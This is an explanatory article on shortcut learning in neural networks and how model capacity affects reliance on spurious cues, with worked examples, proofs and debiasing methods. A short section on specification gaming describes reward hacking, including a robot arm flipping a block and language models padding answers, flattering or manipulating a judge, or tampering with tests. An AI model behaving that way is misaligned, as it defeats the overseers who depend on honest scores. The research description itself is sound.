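# Limited model capacity and reliance on shortcuts

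## What capacity and shortcuts are, and how reliance on a shortcut is measured

In machine learning, a shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training data or on the measured score but not on the task the designer intended. A neural network learns by adjusting its parameters, a large set of numbers, until its outputs fit the training examples, and a rule that fits them for the wrong reason can lower the error as much as the right one. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gathered such failures from image recognition, language processing, medical scans and hiring software, and argued that many of them are symptoms of one problem. A network may have little capacity because it is small or because someone has compressed it. Whether such a network relies on shortcuts more than a large one does depends on what "capacity" means and how reliance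 is measured.

The usual image example is the Waterbirds dataset. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it by placing photographed birds on new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land; only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A network that uses only the background will therefore classify most of the training images correctly.

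In natural language inference, the task is to decide whether one sentence implies another. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", and a system can get this right just by checking that every word of the second sentence occurs in the first. The same rule gives the wrong answer when the first sentence is "The actor was paid by the judge", which does not imply "The actor paid the judge". In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted 2,158 examples that support this word-overlap rule and 261 that contradict it in MNLI, a standard training set. Even those 261 are weak evidence against the rule, because 133 of them have a negation in the first sentence only, and a network could handle these with a second crude rule about the word "not".

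The shape of the bird and the grammar of the sentence are core features, the properties of the input that determine the correct answer. Background and word overlap are spurious features, which correlate with the correct answer in the training data but don't determine it. How readily a network relies on a spurious feature depends on the feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the training labels) and availability (how easily the network can extract it from the input), terms used by Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. In their experiments, networks could rely more on a less predictive feature if it was available enough. Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to use the simplest feature that lowers the training loss, the error that training reduces. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues,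 2020) found that networks used only the simplest feature on some constructed datasets.

Ordinary testing does not detect reliance on a shortcut, because the usual test set is a random portion of the same data as the training set and contains the same coincidences. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures arranged the same way, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes changed corners, because it had learned the positions. A rule based on position passes the usual test as easily as a rule based on shape. Only data that differ systematically from the training set, called out-of-distribution data, can distinguish the two rules.

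### Three things called capacity

In the strict sense, capacity is the range of functions a network can represent. The network's number of parameters, width (units per layer), depth (number of layers) and numerical precision determine that range. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) calls this representational capacity.

One way to probe a network's capacity is to train it on random labels. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) describes doing this with standard networks and images. The networks could only memorize individual examples, yet training went largely as before. A network is overparameterized if it can fit every training example exactly and underparameterized if it can't, so the same network can be either, depending on the dataset. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports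 that narrow image networks could not memorize the whole training set with random labels, but that accuracy rose with width until it leveled off at 100%.

Training can constrain how much of its capacity a network can use, and the usable part is often called its effective capacity. Regularisation, meaning any penalty or restriction that keeps a network from fitting its data too closely, lowers effective capacity without removing any parameters. In the random-label experiments, a penalty on one layer pushed that layer's random-label accuracy towards zero, and the network's accuracy on ordinary test images rose.

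Compression is another way to reduce a model's capacity. Pruning deletes parameters from a trained network, quantization stores them at lower precision, and distillation trains a small network to copy a large one. All three produce a smaller model shaped partly by the large network's training. A small network trained from scratch lacks that influence, so the two can behave differently even with the same number of parameters.

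Capability is how well a trained model performs tasks, and it depends on data and training as much as on capacity. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied agents that learn by trial and error from a reward. They used network size as one proxy for capability, but noted that a larger network does not always make a more capable agent. They also varied the number of training steps, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations.

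Many arguments about small models and shortcuts switch between these meanings. A study that varies the width of a network trained from scratch is not direct evidence of how quantization affects a network that is already trained. Language models sold as "small" and "large" usually differ in training data and fine-tuning too, so a difference in their behaviour is at best weak evidence about the effect of parameter count.

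Even under one definition of capacity, reducing it can raise or lower accuracy on the worst-served group, depending on the training objective. Sagawa and colleagues kept the same image network and strengthened a penalty on large parameter values. Accuracy on the worst-served group of Waterbirds images fell from 60.0% to 21.3% under ordinary training, but rose from 76.9% to 84.6% under a method that minimises the loss of the worst group.

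### Measuring reliance on a shortcut

The most common measure for classifiers is worst-group error. The experimenter sorts the test examples by correct label and by spurious feature, which gives four groups for Waterbirds, computes the error rate in each, and reports the highest:

$$\mathrm{Err}_{\mathrm{wg}}(w) = \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y \mid g}\left[\ell_{0\text{-}1}(w;(x,y))\right]$$

Here $w$ is the model, $g$ is a group, and $\ell_{0\text{-}1}$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The network with 60.0% accuracy on its worst group, an error of 40%, averaged 97.3% on the whole test set, so almost none of the problem was visible in the average. This measure works only if someone already suspects the cue, because otherwise there are no groups to sort by.

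Another approach is to build a test set on which the cue misleads. McCoy and colleagues built one for word overlap, called HANS, from template sentences. The models they tested mostly scored below 10% on it. A model that merely lacked the skill would guess and score about 50%, so a model that is wrong nine times in ten must be applying a rule consistently.

Shah and colleagues removed the link between a feature and the label, rather than reversing it, by shuffling the feature's values across the test examples. If accuracy on a two-way task then drops to 50%, the model was relying on that feature alone. If accuracy doesn't change, the model was ignoring the feature.

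These measures can disagree about which of two models relies more on a shortcut. Suppose a weak and a strong classifier sort birds in a test set with equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, and each classifier does equally well on both kinds. The figures are invented.

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy where the background agrees with the bird | 60% | 98% |
| Accuracy where the background misleads | 42% | 62% |
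| Accuracy with backgrounds shuffled at random | 51% | 80% |
| Points lost through shuffling | 9 | 18 |
| Share of above-chance accuracy lost | 90% | 38% |

The strong model looks twice as reliant on the background when reliance is measured by points lost, but the weak model looks more reliant when it is measured by worst-group error, which is 58% for the weak model and 38% for the strong one. The two measures rank the models differently because of a floor effect, a distortion that arises when a weak model is already near chance and has little accuracy left to lose. The weak model started only 10 points above guessing, so shuffling could hardly lower its accuracy by more than 10 points. It lost 9, so nearly all of its above-chance accuracy depended on the background. The strong model lost more points but still recognised most of the birds.

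A comparison of small and large networks that reports only the drop in accuracy will therefore tend to make the large ones look worse. Worst-group error tends to favor the large ones instead, because it also counts errors that don't come from the shortcut. For example, a model that guesses by coin flip uses no cue, but its 50% error in every group ranks it below the strong model in the table.

There are partial remedies. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, train the same architecture twice, once on data that contain the misleading pattern and once on clean data, then test both networks on clean data and take the difference in error. This removes the mistakes the architecture would have made anyway, but chance accuracy still limits the measured difference. On a two-way task, a network that errs 48% of the time after clean training can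 lose only two more points before it reaches chance. Hermann and colleagues subtract the reliance of the statistically best possible classifier, because a cue that carries real information deserves some weight. This correction is fair, but it requires working out the best classifier, which can't be done for photographs of birds. In practice, the safest course is to report accuracy with and without the cue, alongside the chance level, rather than a single number.

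### Cues, memorised examples and exploited scores

A network that scores well without learning the task may have relied on a shortcut, memorised training examples, or done both. In the scheme of Geirhos and colleagues, memorised answers fail on the ordinary test set, while a shortcut works there and fails only on images of a different kind. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) informally uses "memorizing" to describe a large network that fits the rare exceptions in its training data perfectly but gets new exceptions of the same kind wrong.

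Specification gaming is different from relying on a shortcut. It means scoring well on the stated objective without achieving what the designer intended, and is commonly called reward hacking when the objective is a reward. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm earned the reward without stacking the blocks by turning the red one upside down, which raised its bottom face.

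Geirhos and colleagues count reward hacking as shortcut learning in agents. Like other shortcuts, it relies on a rule that satisfies what the designer measured but fails at what the designer wanted. However, the network that relied on the water behind the duck only had to pick up a regularity already in its training data. In reward hacking, the learner's own actions produce the score, and there may be no recorded example of the flipped block until the arm flips it. The learner therefore has to find the exploit first, which can take skill.

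*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) distinguishes the true reward, which reflects what the designer wants, from the proxy reward, which the agent is trained on. A reasonable proxy correlates with the true reward under some ordinary pattern of behaviour, called the base policy. For example, average traffic speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes as long as cars drive roughly the way people drive. Training on the proxy then moves the agent away from the base policy, and the correlation can break down. The agent changes the data through its own behaviour, whereas a classifier with a shortcut keeps scoring well until someone else changes the data.

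With language models, the same feature can be both a spurious cue and an exploit. If a judge model has learned to prefer long answers, length is a spurious feature for the judge, and a second model trained against this judge can earn reward by padding its text. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) arranges such behaviour in levels, from exploiting surface features such as length and flattery, to fabricating reasoning and manipulating the judge, to tampering with the tests or tools that produce the score.

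Wang and colleagues define the proxy gap for an output $y$ to a prompt $x$ as

$$\Delta(x,y) = r^{\star}(x,y) - \tilde{r}(x,y)$$

with $r^{\star}$ the true reward and $\tilde{r}$ the proxy. A strongly negative value means that the score flatters the output. The gap is only meaningful if both rewards are on the same scale, and it has a floor problem of its own. Take a weak agent with a proxy score of 30 and a true score of 28, and a strong one with 90 and 60. The strong agent's gap is fifteen times as large, although it does the job more than twice as well.

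Laidlaw and colleagues avoid this by counting reward hacking only when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. If the base policy's true reward is 25, neither agent has hacked the reward. A third agent that reached 90 on the proxy while its true reward fell to 20 would count as reward hacking. This threshold sensibly excludes results that are merely mediocre, but it also excludes an agent that games part of its task and does the rest well.

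### Two opposed expectations

Recognising a bird in any pose against any background takes more capacity than recognising water, so small networks might be expected to rely more on shortcuts because they can't learn the intended rule. The weak point in this argument is the assumption that they lack the capacity. McCoy and colleagues attributed the failures they saw largely to the training data. BERT, the strongest of their models, could tell subject from object in other researchers' tests, but still scored 0% on sentences that swapped the two.

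The opposite prediction is that spare capacity increases reliance on the shortcut. A large network can keep the background rule, memorise every exception to it (the landbirds over water as well as the 56 waterbirds on land), and reach zero training error. When the learner takes actions, greater ability may also help it find an exploit. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good learning algorithm may discover an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one would miss, leaving the poorer one closer to what the designer wanted.

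Both predictions could hold for the same task at different network sizes. A network too narrow to represent the shape of a bird would rely on the background. A somewhat wider network could represent shape but not memorise the exceptions, so it would have to use shape if training penalised mistakes on the exceptions heavily enough. A much wider network could rely on the background and memorise the exceptions separately.

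## Why a network with little capacity may settle for the simple cue

A task with three input bits shows exactly when a network lacks the capacity for the intended rule. Each bit is +1 or −1. The first two, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are independent coin flips. The label is their product, which is +1 when they match and −1 when they differ. This function is called exclusive-or (XOR), and the product $x_1x_2$ is the core feature. The third bit, $x_3$, is the spurious feature and agrees with the label 90% of the time.

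A hidden ReLU (rectified linear unit) takes a weighted sum of the bits, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. A network with one such unit can switch its answer at only one value of the weighted sum. If the eight possible inputs are the corners of a cube, the network makes one flat cut through the cube, and its answer is +1 on one side and −1 on the other.

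The cut that copies $x_3$ is right 90% of the time. A slightly better cut outputs +1 whenever $x_1+x_2+2x_3+1$ is positive. The table shows it alongside a network with two units, which computes $|x_1+x_2|-1$.

| $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | Label | Share of data | One-unit score | One-unit answer | Two-unit answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, +1 | +1 | 22.5% | 5 | +1 | +1 |
| −1, −1, +1 | +1 | 22.5% | 1 | +1 | +1 |
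| +1, −1, −1 | −1 | 22.5% | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1, +1, −1 | −1 | 22.5% | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| +1, +1, −1 | +1 | 2.5% | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| −1, −1, −1 | +1 | 2.5% | −3 | −1 (wrong) | +1 |
| +1, −1, +1 | −1 | 2.5% | 3 | +1 (wrong) | −1 |
| −1, +1, +1 | −1 | 2.5% | 3 | +1 (wrong) | −1 |

The one-unit network correctly classifies the four common cases and one of the four rare cases in which $x_3$ is misleading, for an accuracy of 92.5%.

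No single cut does better. Each misleading case sits at the opposite corner of the cube from an agreeing case with the same label, and the score at the centre of the cube is the average of the scores at any two opposite corners. If a cut got all the agreeing cases right, plus one misleading case labelled +1 and one labelled −1, the centre would have to be on both sides of the cut, which is impossible. A cut also can't get all the agreeing cases and two misleading cases with the same label right, because those two share a face of the cube with two agreeing cases of the other label, and the same argument applies at the centre of that face. Getting an agreeing case wrong would lose 22.5 points and gain at most 7.5.

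Two units are enough to compute the intended rule. One computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ and the other $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1-x_2)$. Their sum is 2 when the bits match and 0 when they differ, so subtracting 1 gives the label without using $x_3$.

With fewer than two units, then, the most accurate network relies on the shortcut. Its average accuracy looks respectable, but it is wrong every time the label is −1 and $x_3$ is +1, so its worst-group error is 100%. More data or longer training would not help. Weighting the misleading cases more heavily could produce a cut that ignores $x_3$, but the best such cut is right only 75% of the time. The cue does not have to be strong, either. If $x_3$ agrees with the label with probability $p$, the best cut that uses it has accuracy $p+(1-p)/4$, which exceeds 75% once $p$ is above two-thirds.

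### A rule within reach that training does not find

A network with more units can represent XOR, but training still has to find the parameters that do so. The usual method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly takes a small batch of examples and changes every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved that SGD can learn the cue but not the rule in a task almost identical to the one above.

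The inputs have $d$ bits. The label is the XOR of the first two (with the sign reversed, which makes no difference), the third bit matches the label except in a fraction $\lambda$ of cases, and the rest are random noise. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, and SGD trains both layers together. Every step uses fresh examples, so memorisation has no effect. Because the units have no bias terms, the smallest optimal classifier in this model has four units, not two.

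The theorem compares the majority group, where the third bit agrees with the label, with the minority group, where it misleads. With probability at least $1-d^{-C}$, for a large constant $C$, the trained network satisfies

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{majority}} \ge 1-d^{-C}, \qquad \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{minority}} \le d^{-C}.$$

As the number of bits grows, error goes to zero on the majority group and to 100% on the minority group. The result holds after about $\log(d)/\eta$ steps, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. An earlier proof showed that this much training is enough to learn XOR when the third bit carries no information. So the network has enough capacity and data to learn the rule, but the cue prevents it from doing so in that time.

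The cue prevails because of the gradients at the start of training. The third bit correlates with the label on its own, so from the first step SGD pushes each unit's weight on that bit in a consistent direction. $x_1$ and $x_2$ correlate with the label only as a pair, so a unit's XOR component grows mainly in proportion to what its random starting weights gave it. Both components grow exponentially at first, but the cue has a head start of roughly a factor of $\sqrt{d}$, or ten when there are 100 bits.

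Later in training, reliance on the cue slows the learning of the rule. The logistic loss, a standard loss for classification, weights each example by the probability that the network assigns to the wrong answer. Once the network uses the third bit to classify the majority examples confidently, those examples contribute little to the gradient. The growth rate of the XOR component then falls to about $e^{-\bar\gamma}$ times its earlier value, where $\bar\gamma$ is the network's average confidence in the cue, measured in log-odds, the scale of its raw output.

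Minority examples would still push towards XOR, but the theorem assumes that they are vanishingly rare: $\lambda$ has to shrink faster than $1/\log d$. This is the main limit on the result. If $\lambda$ stays fixed, confidence in the cue stops growing once it matches the cue's actual reliability, and the minority examples keep some force. In a simplified model with a single unit, LaBonte and Muthukumar found that the XOR component then grows at the rate

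$$R(\lambda)=2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

and eventually overtakes the cue. The rate is about 0.40 when the cue misleads in 10% of cases and 0.09 when it misleads in 1%, so a tenfold cut in exceptions slows learning by a factor of more than four.

Their simulations fit this explanation. In a run with 100 bits, ten hidden units and a cue that was right 90% of the time, the weights on the third bit dominated and the XOR weights stayed small, although ten units are more than enough for XOR. With weaker cues, several units learned XOR around step 500. The network then split into units for the cue and units for the rule, and a 50-unit version eventually classified both groups perfectly.

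The theorem's conclusion holds for widths from slightly more than $\log^5 d$ units up to a power of $d$, so extra width within that range does not help the network learn the core feature in the stated training time. The theorem doesn't establish whether a wider network would learn XOR sooner after that time, and it doesn't cover very narrow networks, where the three-bit example gives reason for concern.

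### Time, data and occupied units

A network that is slow to learn the core feature can still learn it with longer training if the supply of examples is unlimited. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, trained a network with 100 hidden units on parities, which are products of several bits (XOR is the parity of two). In one of their main set-ups, the core feature was a product of ten bits and the cue was a product of four others. The network learned the cue early and the core feature much later. With fresh examples at every step, it eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even when the cue agreed with it 99% of the time.

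The cue delays learning of the core feature by weakening the gradient towards it. Under idealised assumptions, once part of the network has learned the cue as well as possible, this gradient is $4\lambda(1-\lambda)$ times what it would be without the correlation, where $\lambda$ is again the share of misleading cases. The gradient is therefore at 36% of its normal strength when the cue is right 90% of the time, and at 4% when it is right 99% of the time. In the experiments, training time changed little until the cue was right about 80% of the time, then rose sharply.

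A network learns the core feature less reliably when its dataset is fixed. When Qiu and colleagues trained the network on a fixed set of 20,000 examples, many runs on the parity task ended with little correlation between the network's answers and the core feature, and the outcome depended heavily on the random starting weights. Most practical training resembles this case more than training with unlimited data.

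The same analysis suggests that low capacity could matter even when a network has more than the minimum the rule requires. Under certain conditions on the weights, a unit that has learned the cue receives no gradient towards the core feature, so it stays with the cue and the rest of the network has to learn the rule without it. Qiu and colleagues infer that a small network may never learn the core feature, because the cue has taken up too many of its units. In the three-bit task, a two-unit network with one unit stuck on $x_3$ has only one unit left, and one unit can't compute XOR. In practice, a network would then need enough capacity for the rule plus whatever the cue uses up.

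A wider network may also be more likely to contain useful units by chance. One proof by Qiu and colleagues guarantees that a network learns the cue if it has at least $2^s\log(2s/\delta)$ units, where $s$ is the number of bits in the cue and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. This number is large because the proof relies on a few units starting with a favourable pattern of signs. The same argument for a ten-bit rule would require at least 64 times as many units as for a four-bit cue. Networks can need far fewer units in practice, since one with 100 units learned the ten-bit rule in the experiments. Still, the proof gives a reason to expect wide networks to learn complex rules more readily. Qiu and colleagues did not test the prediction about small networks, so it remains a plausible conjecture.

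### When larger networks ignore the complex feature

Shah and colleagues found that larger networks did not show less simplicity bias, which suggests that lack of capacity is not its main cause. They defined a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the decision boundary it requires. Their simplest feature requires one piece, while a "5-slab" feature, in which the two classes alternate in five bands, requires four.

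One dataset had a single linear feature and 49 slab features, each enough on its own to classify every example. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all used only the linear feature. Shuffling that feature reduced performance to chance, while shuffling all 49 slab features together had no effect. When the experimenters removed the linear feature, the same kinds of network reached 100% accuracy using the slab features, so they did have the capacity to learn them. Even a network with 2,000 hidden units relied entirely on the linear feature when given 249 slab features alongside it.

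An image version gave the same result. Each picture showed a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks, including ResNet50, DenseNet121 and GoogLeNet, classified the pictures by the digit and ignored the vehicle. GoogLeNet reached 95.4% accuracy when it had to tell cars from trucks without the digits.

In those tests, networks could ignore the complex features without losing accuracy on ordinary test data, because the simple one was always right. Shah and colleagues also trained six networks on a noisier dataset, where the linear feature could support only 95% accuracy but each of the 7-slab features could support 100%. The networks had one or two hidden layers with 100, 200 or 300 units each, and were trained after a search over the training settings. Test accuracy ranged from 94.0% to 94.9%, and shuffling the linear feature cut it to just under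 50% in every case. Training accuracy was 98.4% or higher, which suggests that the networks memorised many of the examples that the linear feature got wrong instead of learning the slabs.

Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for networks with one hidden layer, trained on data with a linear feature, a 3-slab feature and noise. After training, the weights on the linear feature are roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as those on the slab feature, where $d$ is the number of inputs. The proof holds even when the number of hidden units grows almost as fast as $d^2$, so the network can be heavily overparameterized.

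These experiments are strong evidence that size alone does not eliminate simplicity bias, but much weaker evidence on whether small networks are worse. All the networks relied completely on the simple feature, so no difference between sizes could appear, and all were large enough to learn the slabs. The data are also artificial. Features in photographs rarely separate so cleanly, and the best alternative to the background rarely predicts the label perfectly.

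### How a hidden layer can add bias

Hermann and colleagues separated a feature's availability from the capacity needed to use it. Each input in their experiments was a list of 100 numbers, the sum of a core signal and a spurious signal that pointed in different random directions. The core feature predicted the label 90% of the time and the spurious feature somewhat less often. The researchers made the spurious feature more available by multiplying its signal by a constant. Both features were linearly related to the label, so even a linear model could represent the best rule.

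Linear models showed little bias, giving the spurious feature about as much weight as its predictivity justified. Adding one hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units produced a clear bias towards the stronger signal. The bias increased with depth when the spurious feature was right 85% of the time and 64 times as strong as the core one. To check that the nonlinearity was responsible, Hermann and colleagues compared networks with two hidden layers of 128 units. Those with ReLU or tanh units were more biased than those with linear units.

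The linear model, which can represent the fewest functions of all the models compared, came closest to the statistically ideal use of the two features. This is the clearest evidence against the view that more expressive networks rely less on shortcuts.

The result is compatible with the XOR example because the core features differ. A linear model can't represent XOR, so it needs hidden units to learn the intended rule. In Hermann and colleagues' experiments, the network could represent the rule without a hidden layer, and adding one only changed which feature it came to rely on. Whether extra capacity helps therefore depends on whether the smaller network could already use the core feature.

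Availability matters in images too. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square in each picture and used their colours as the two features. When the circle had four times the area of the square, ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied on the circle more than it should have, even when the circle was less predictive. On Waterbirds pictures whose background suggested the wrong answer, accuracy rose when the experimenters enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background or removed the background's colour. A large background is highly available because it fills many pixels. The length of an answer is similarly available to a model that grades text.

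### Very wide networks

The neural tangent kernel lets theorists work out more about networks of infinite width than about ordinary ones. It takes two inputs and measures how much a training step on one changes the network's output on the other. The kernel changes during training in a finite network, but in the limit of infinite width it stays fixed and determines the whole course of training.

The kernel breaks the network's output into separate patterns over the data, called eigenfunctions. Each has an eigenvalue, which sets how fast the network learns it. With squared-error loss, the fraction of a pattern still unlearned at time $t$ is $e^{-\eta\kappa t}$, where $\kappa$ is the eigenvalue. If two patterns have eigenvalues of 10 and 1, the network has learned only about 37% of the second by the time it has learned 99% of the first.

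Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, showed that shortcuts can be the patterns with the largest eigenvalues. They modelled the training data as clusters, such as waterbirds over water and waterbirds over land, and analysed linear networks. In this setting, patterns that point towards larger clusters have larger eigenvalues. The network would therefore learn the pattern for waterbirds over water before the one for waterbirds over land.

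The head start alone would not matter if the network caught up on the rest. But Lim and colleagues found that the large clusters keep more influence after training has finished. When the cluster centres lie at right angles to each other, the final weight on the direction of cluster $k$ has the size

$$|w_k|=\frac{\pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert}{\sum_i \pi_i\sigma_i^2+\pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2},$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data, $\mu_k$ its centre and $\sigma_k^2$ its spread. Suppose that one cluster holds 45% of the data and another 5%, with every centre at distance 1 from the origin. If the spread is 1 in every cluster, the weights are 0.31 and 0.05, a ratio of more than six to one. If the spread is only 0.01, they are 0.98 and 0.83. The imbalance in the data has a lasting effect only when the clusters are broad, as real images tend to be.

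This qualifies the finding that linear models are nearly unbiased, because a linear model can rely on a common cue even if it doesn't rely on a prominent one. Hermann and colleagues made the cue more prominent, while Lim and colleagues increased the number of examples that contain it. Hermann and colleagues' theory also assumed very small spread, and in the formula above the imbalance makes no difference under that condition.

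For very wide ReLU networks, Hermann and colleagues derived an approximate rule in which the feature with the larger value of $a\mu$ has more influence, where $a$ is the strength of the feature's signal and $\mu$ rises with its predictivity. When two features are equally predictive, the one with the stronger signal always has more influence, so the bias remains even at infinite width. For a core feature that is right 90% of the time and a cue that is right 85% of the time, the values of $\mu$ are about 1.28 and 1.04, so the cue has more influence once its signal is about 1.24 times as strong.

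The kernel results give limited evidence about capacity because the networks that Lim and colleagues analysed can represent only linear functions, even when infinitely wide, so none of them could compute XOR. Their proofs describe how training affects the choice among features that the network can already use. Lim and colleagues also tested a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities. On both datasets, the labels that the shortcut would give aligned better with the top eigenfunctions than the true labels did. This extends the account to a practical network, but only at one size, so it doesn't show whether the alignment gets stronger or weaker as networks grow.

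## Methods that use a small network to find the shortcut

Some methods for removing a shortcut assume that a small network will learn the shortcut and little else. If so, the small network's confident mistakes show which training examples the shortcut gets wrong, and a larger network can learn from those. Nobody has to identify the shortcut in advance. The methods should fail if the small network also learns the core feature, so their results are evidence about what small networks learn. They are weaker evidence about whether large networks are better at avoiding the shortcut, since a large network that ignored it would not need these methods.

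### How a product of experts works

In *Learning from others' mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) used two versions of BERT, a weak model with about 4 million parameters and a main model with 110 million. They trained the weak model on the full training set and froze it, then trained the main model on the combined predictions of the two. They tested the main model alone.

The combination is a product of experts. For each label, it multiplies the probabilities from the two models, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1. This is the same as adding the models' raw outputs, called logits:

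$$e_j = w_j + m_j, \qquad \mathrm{softmax}(e) \propto \mathrm{softmax}(w)\odot\mathrm{softmax}(m)$$

Here $w_j$ and $m_j$ are the weak and main models' logits for label $j$, softmax turns logits into probabilities, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. With only two labels, each model needs a single logit in favour of the correct one, and the gradient on the main model's logit has the size

$$\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial m}\right| = 1-\sigma(m+w),$$

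where $\sigma(m+w)$ is the combined probability of the correct label. If the weak model is already confident and right, the gradient is close to zero. If the weak model is undecided, $w$ is zero and training proceeds as usual. If it is confidently wrong, the main model receives a large gradient even after it has learned the right answer. For example, when the main model gives the right label 95% and the weak model gives it 5%, the combined probability is 50% and the gradient is 0.5. Ordinary training would give 0.05.

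Suppose that the background agrees with the bird in 90 of 100 pictures, and that the main model is untrained and gives each label a probability of 50%. The table adds up the gradients, using invented figures. All the pictures push the main model towards using the bird's shape, but the ten with misleading backgrounds push it away from using the background.

| Training | From the 90 agreeing pictures | From the 10 misleading pictures | Net push towards background | Total push towards shape |
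|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 5 | 40 | 50 |
| Weak model 90% sure of the background's label | 9 | 9 | 0 | 18 |
| Weak model 99% sure of the background's label | 0.9 | 9.9 | −9 | 10.8 |
| Weak model has learned the shape, 99% sure of the right label | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 |

When the weak model's confidence matches the cue's reliability, the effects of the two groups of pictures cancel out, leaving the main model only the shape to learn. If the weak model is too confident in the cue, the main model starts to learn the opposite of what the background suggests. If the weak model has learned the shape, the main model has almost nothing left to learn.

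### Accuracy before and after

At 4 million parameters, the weak model learned mostly shortcuts. Sanh and colleagues sorted 1,000 MNLI training examples that the model got wrong with high confidence. In 43% of them, it predicted a contradiction and the second sentence contained a negation. In another 43%, it predicted entailment and the two sentences shared many words. On HANS, a test built to mislead models that use the word-overlap rule, it scored 99.8% where the rule gives the right answer and 0.4% where the rule fails. The full-size BERT, after ordinary training on the same data, scored 26.7% where the rule fails, so the smaller model relied on the rule more.

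In *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020) trained the weak and main models together. The weak models had at most half as many parameters as the main ones. A small extra loss on the weak model's own predictions encourages it to learn the simple patterns. The method also refits each model's last layer so that the model predicts the label as well as it can by itself. If both models contain the same information, the product of their predictions counts it twice. This raises the loss, so training tends to remove the information from one of them.

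The table compares ordinary training with the two methods. VQA-CP consists of questions about images, and the most common answer to each type of question differs between the training and test sets. In FEVER, the model judges whether evidence supports a claim, and in SQuAD, it answers questions using a passage.

| Method | Test where the cue misleads | Before | After | Ordinary test, before and after |
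|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanh and colleagues | HANS, overlap rule fails | 26.7% | 56.4% | 84.5%, 81.4% |
| | FEVER, rebalanced claims | 55.1% | 60.0% | 85.6%, 82.0% |
| | SQuAD with distracting sentences (F1 score) | 54.0 | 54.9 | 88.7, 83.1 |
| Clark and colleagues | Digits with a coloured patch | 58.5% | 74.3% | 90.3%, 86.7% |
| | VQA-CP | 57.7% | 68.4% | 77.0%, 74.0% |
| | HANS, all sentences | 61.0% | 64.4% | 84.3%, 83.3% |
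| | Animals on misleading backgrounds | 78.4% | 80.0% | 90.7%, 90.1% |

Part of the 30-point gain on the HANS sentences that break the rule came from a general shift away from predicting entailment. Accuracy on the sentences that follow the rule fell from 98.1% to 81.1%, so accuracy over the whole test rose only from 62.4% to 68.8%. The gain on animal photographs was also small. Accuracy reached 87.7% when Clark and colleagues replaced the small network with a model built to use the background, so the small network had isolated only part of the cue.

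### How large the weak model can be

Sanh and colleagues repeated the MNLI experiment with weak models of 4.4 to 41.4 million parameters. As the weak model grew, the main model at first did better on HANS, while its MNLI accuracy fell slowly and then sharply. With the largest weak model, the main model scored 97% on the HANS sentences that break the overlap rule, but 3% on those that follow it and 28% on MNLI, where guessing among the three labels would give about 33%. The main model rejected entailment almost every time, which resembles the reversed push in the invented example.

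For BERT on MNLI, the weak model becomes too capable somewhere below 41 million parameters, and the change is gradual. Even the smallest weak model scored 46.7% on MNLI examples that a model can't solve from the second sentence alone, so it had learned more than the negation cue, though some of the rest may have been word overlap. On SQuAD, Sanh and colleagues suspected that the weak model had learned something useful, because mixing some ordinary loss back in raised the score on passages with distracting sentences from 54.9 to 56.8.

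Clark and colleagues found the same limit. When they trained their weak models first and froze them, the main models always did poorly, sometimes close to chance. They had chosen weak models that did well on their own. The one for visual questions reached 67% on the standard dataset, against 73% for the main model. Training the two together avoided the problem, but only if the models differed in capacity. Using the same network for both often gave worse results than no correction. For the animal photographs, they built the weak model as a branch from an early part of the main network. Branching after the first block of layers worked, branching after the second worked slightly less well, and branching after the third made results worse.

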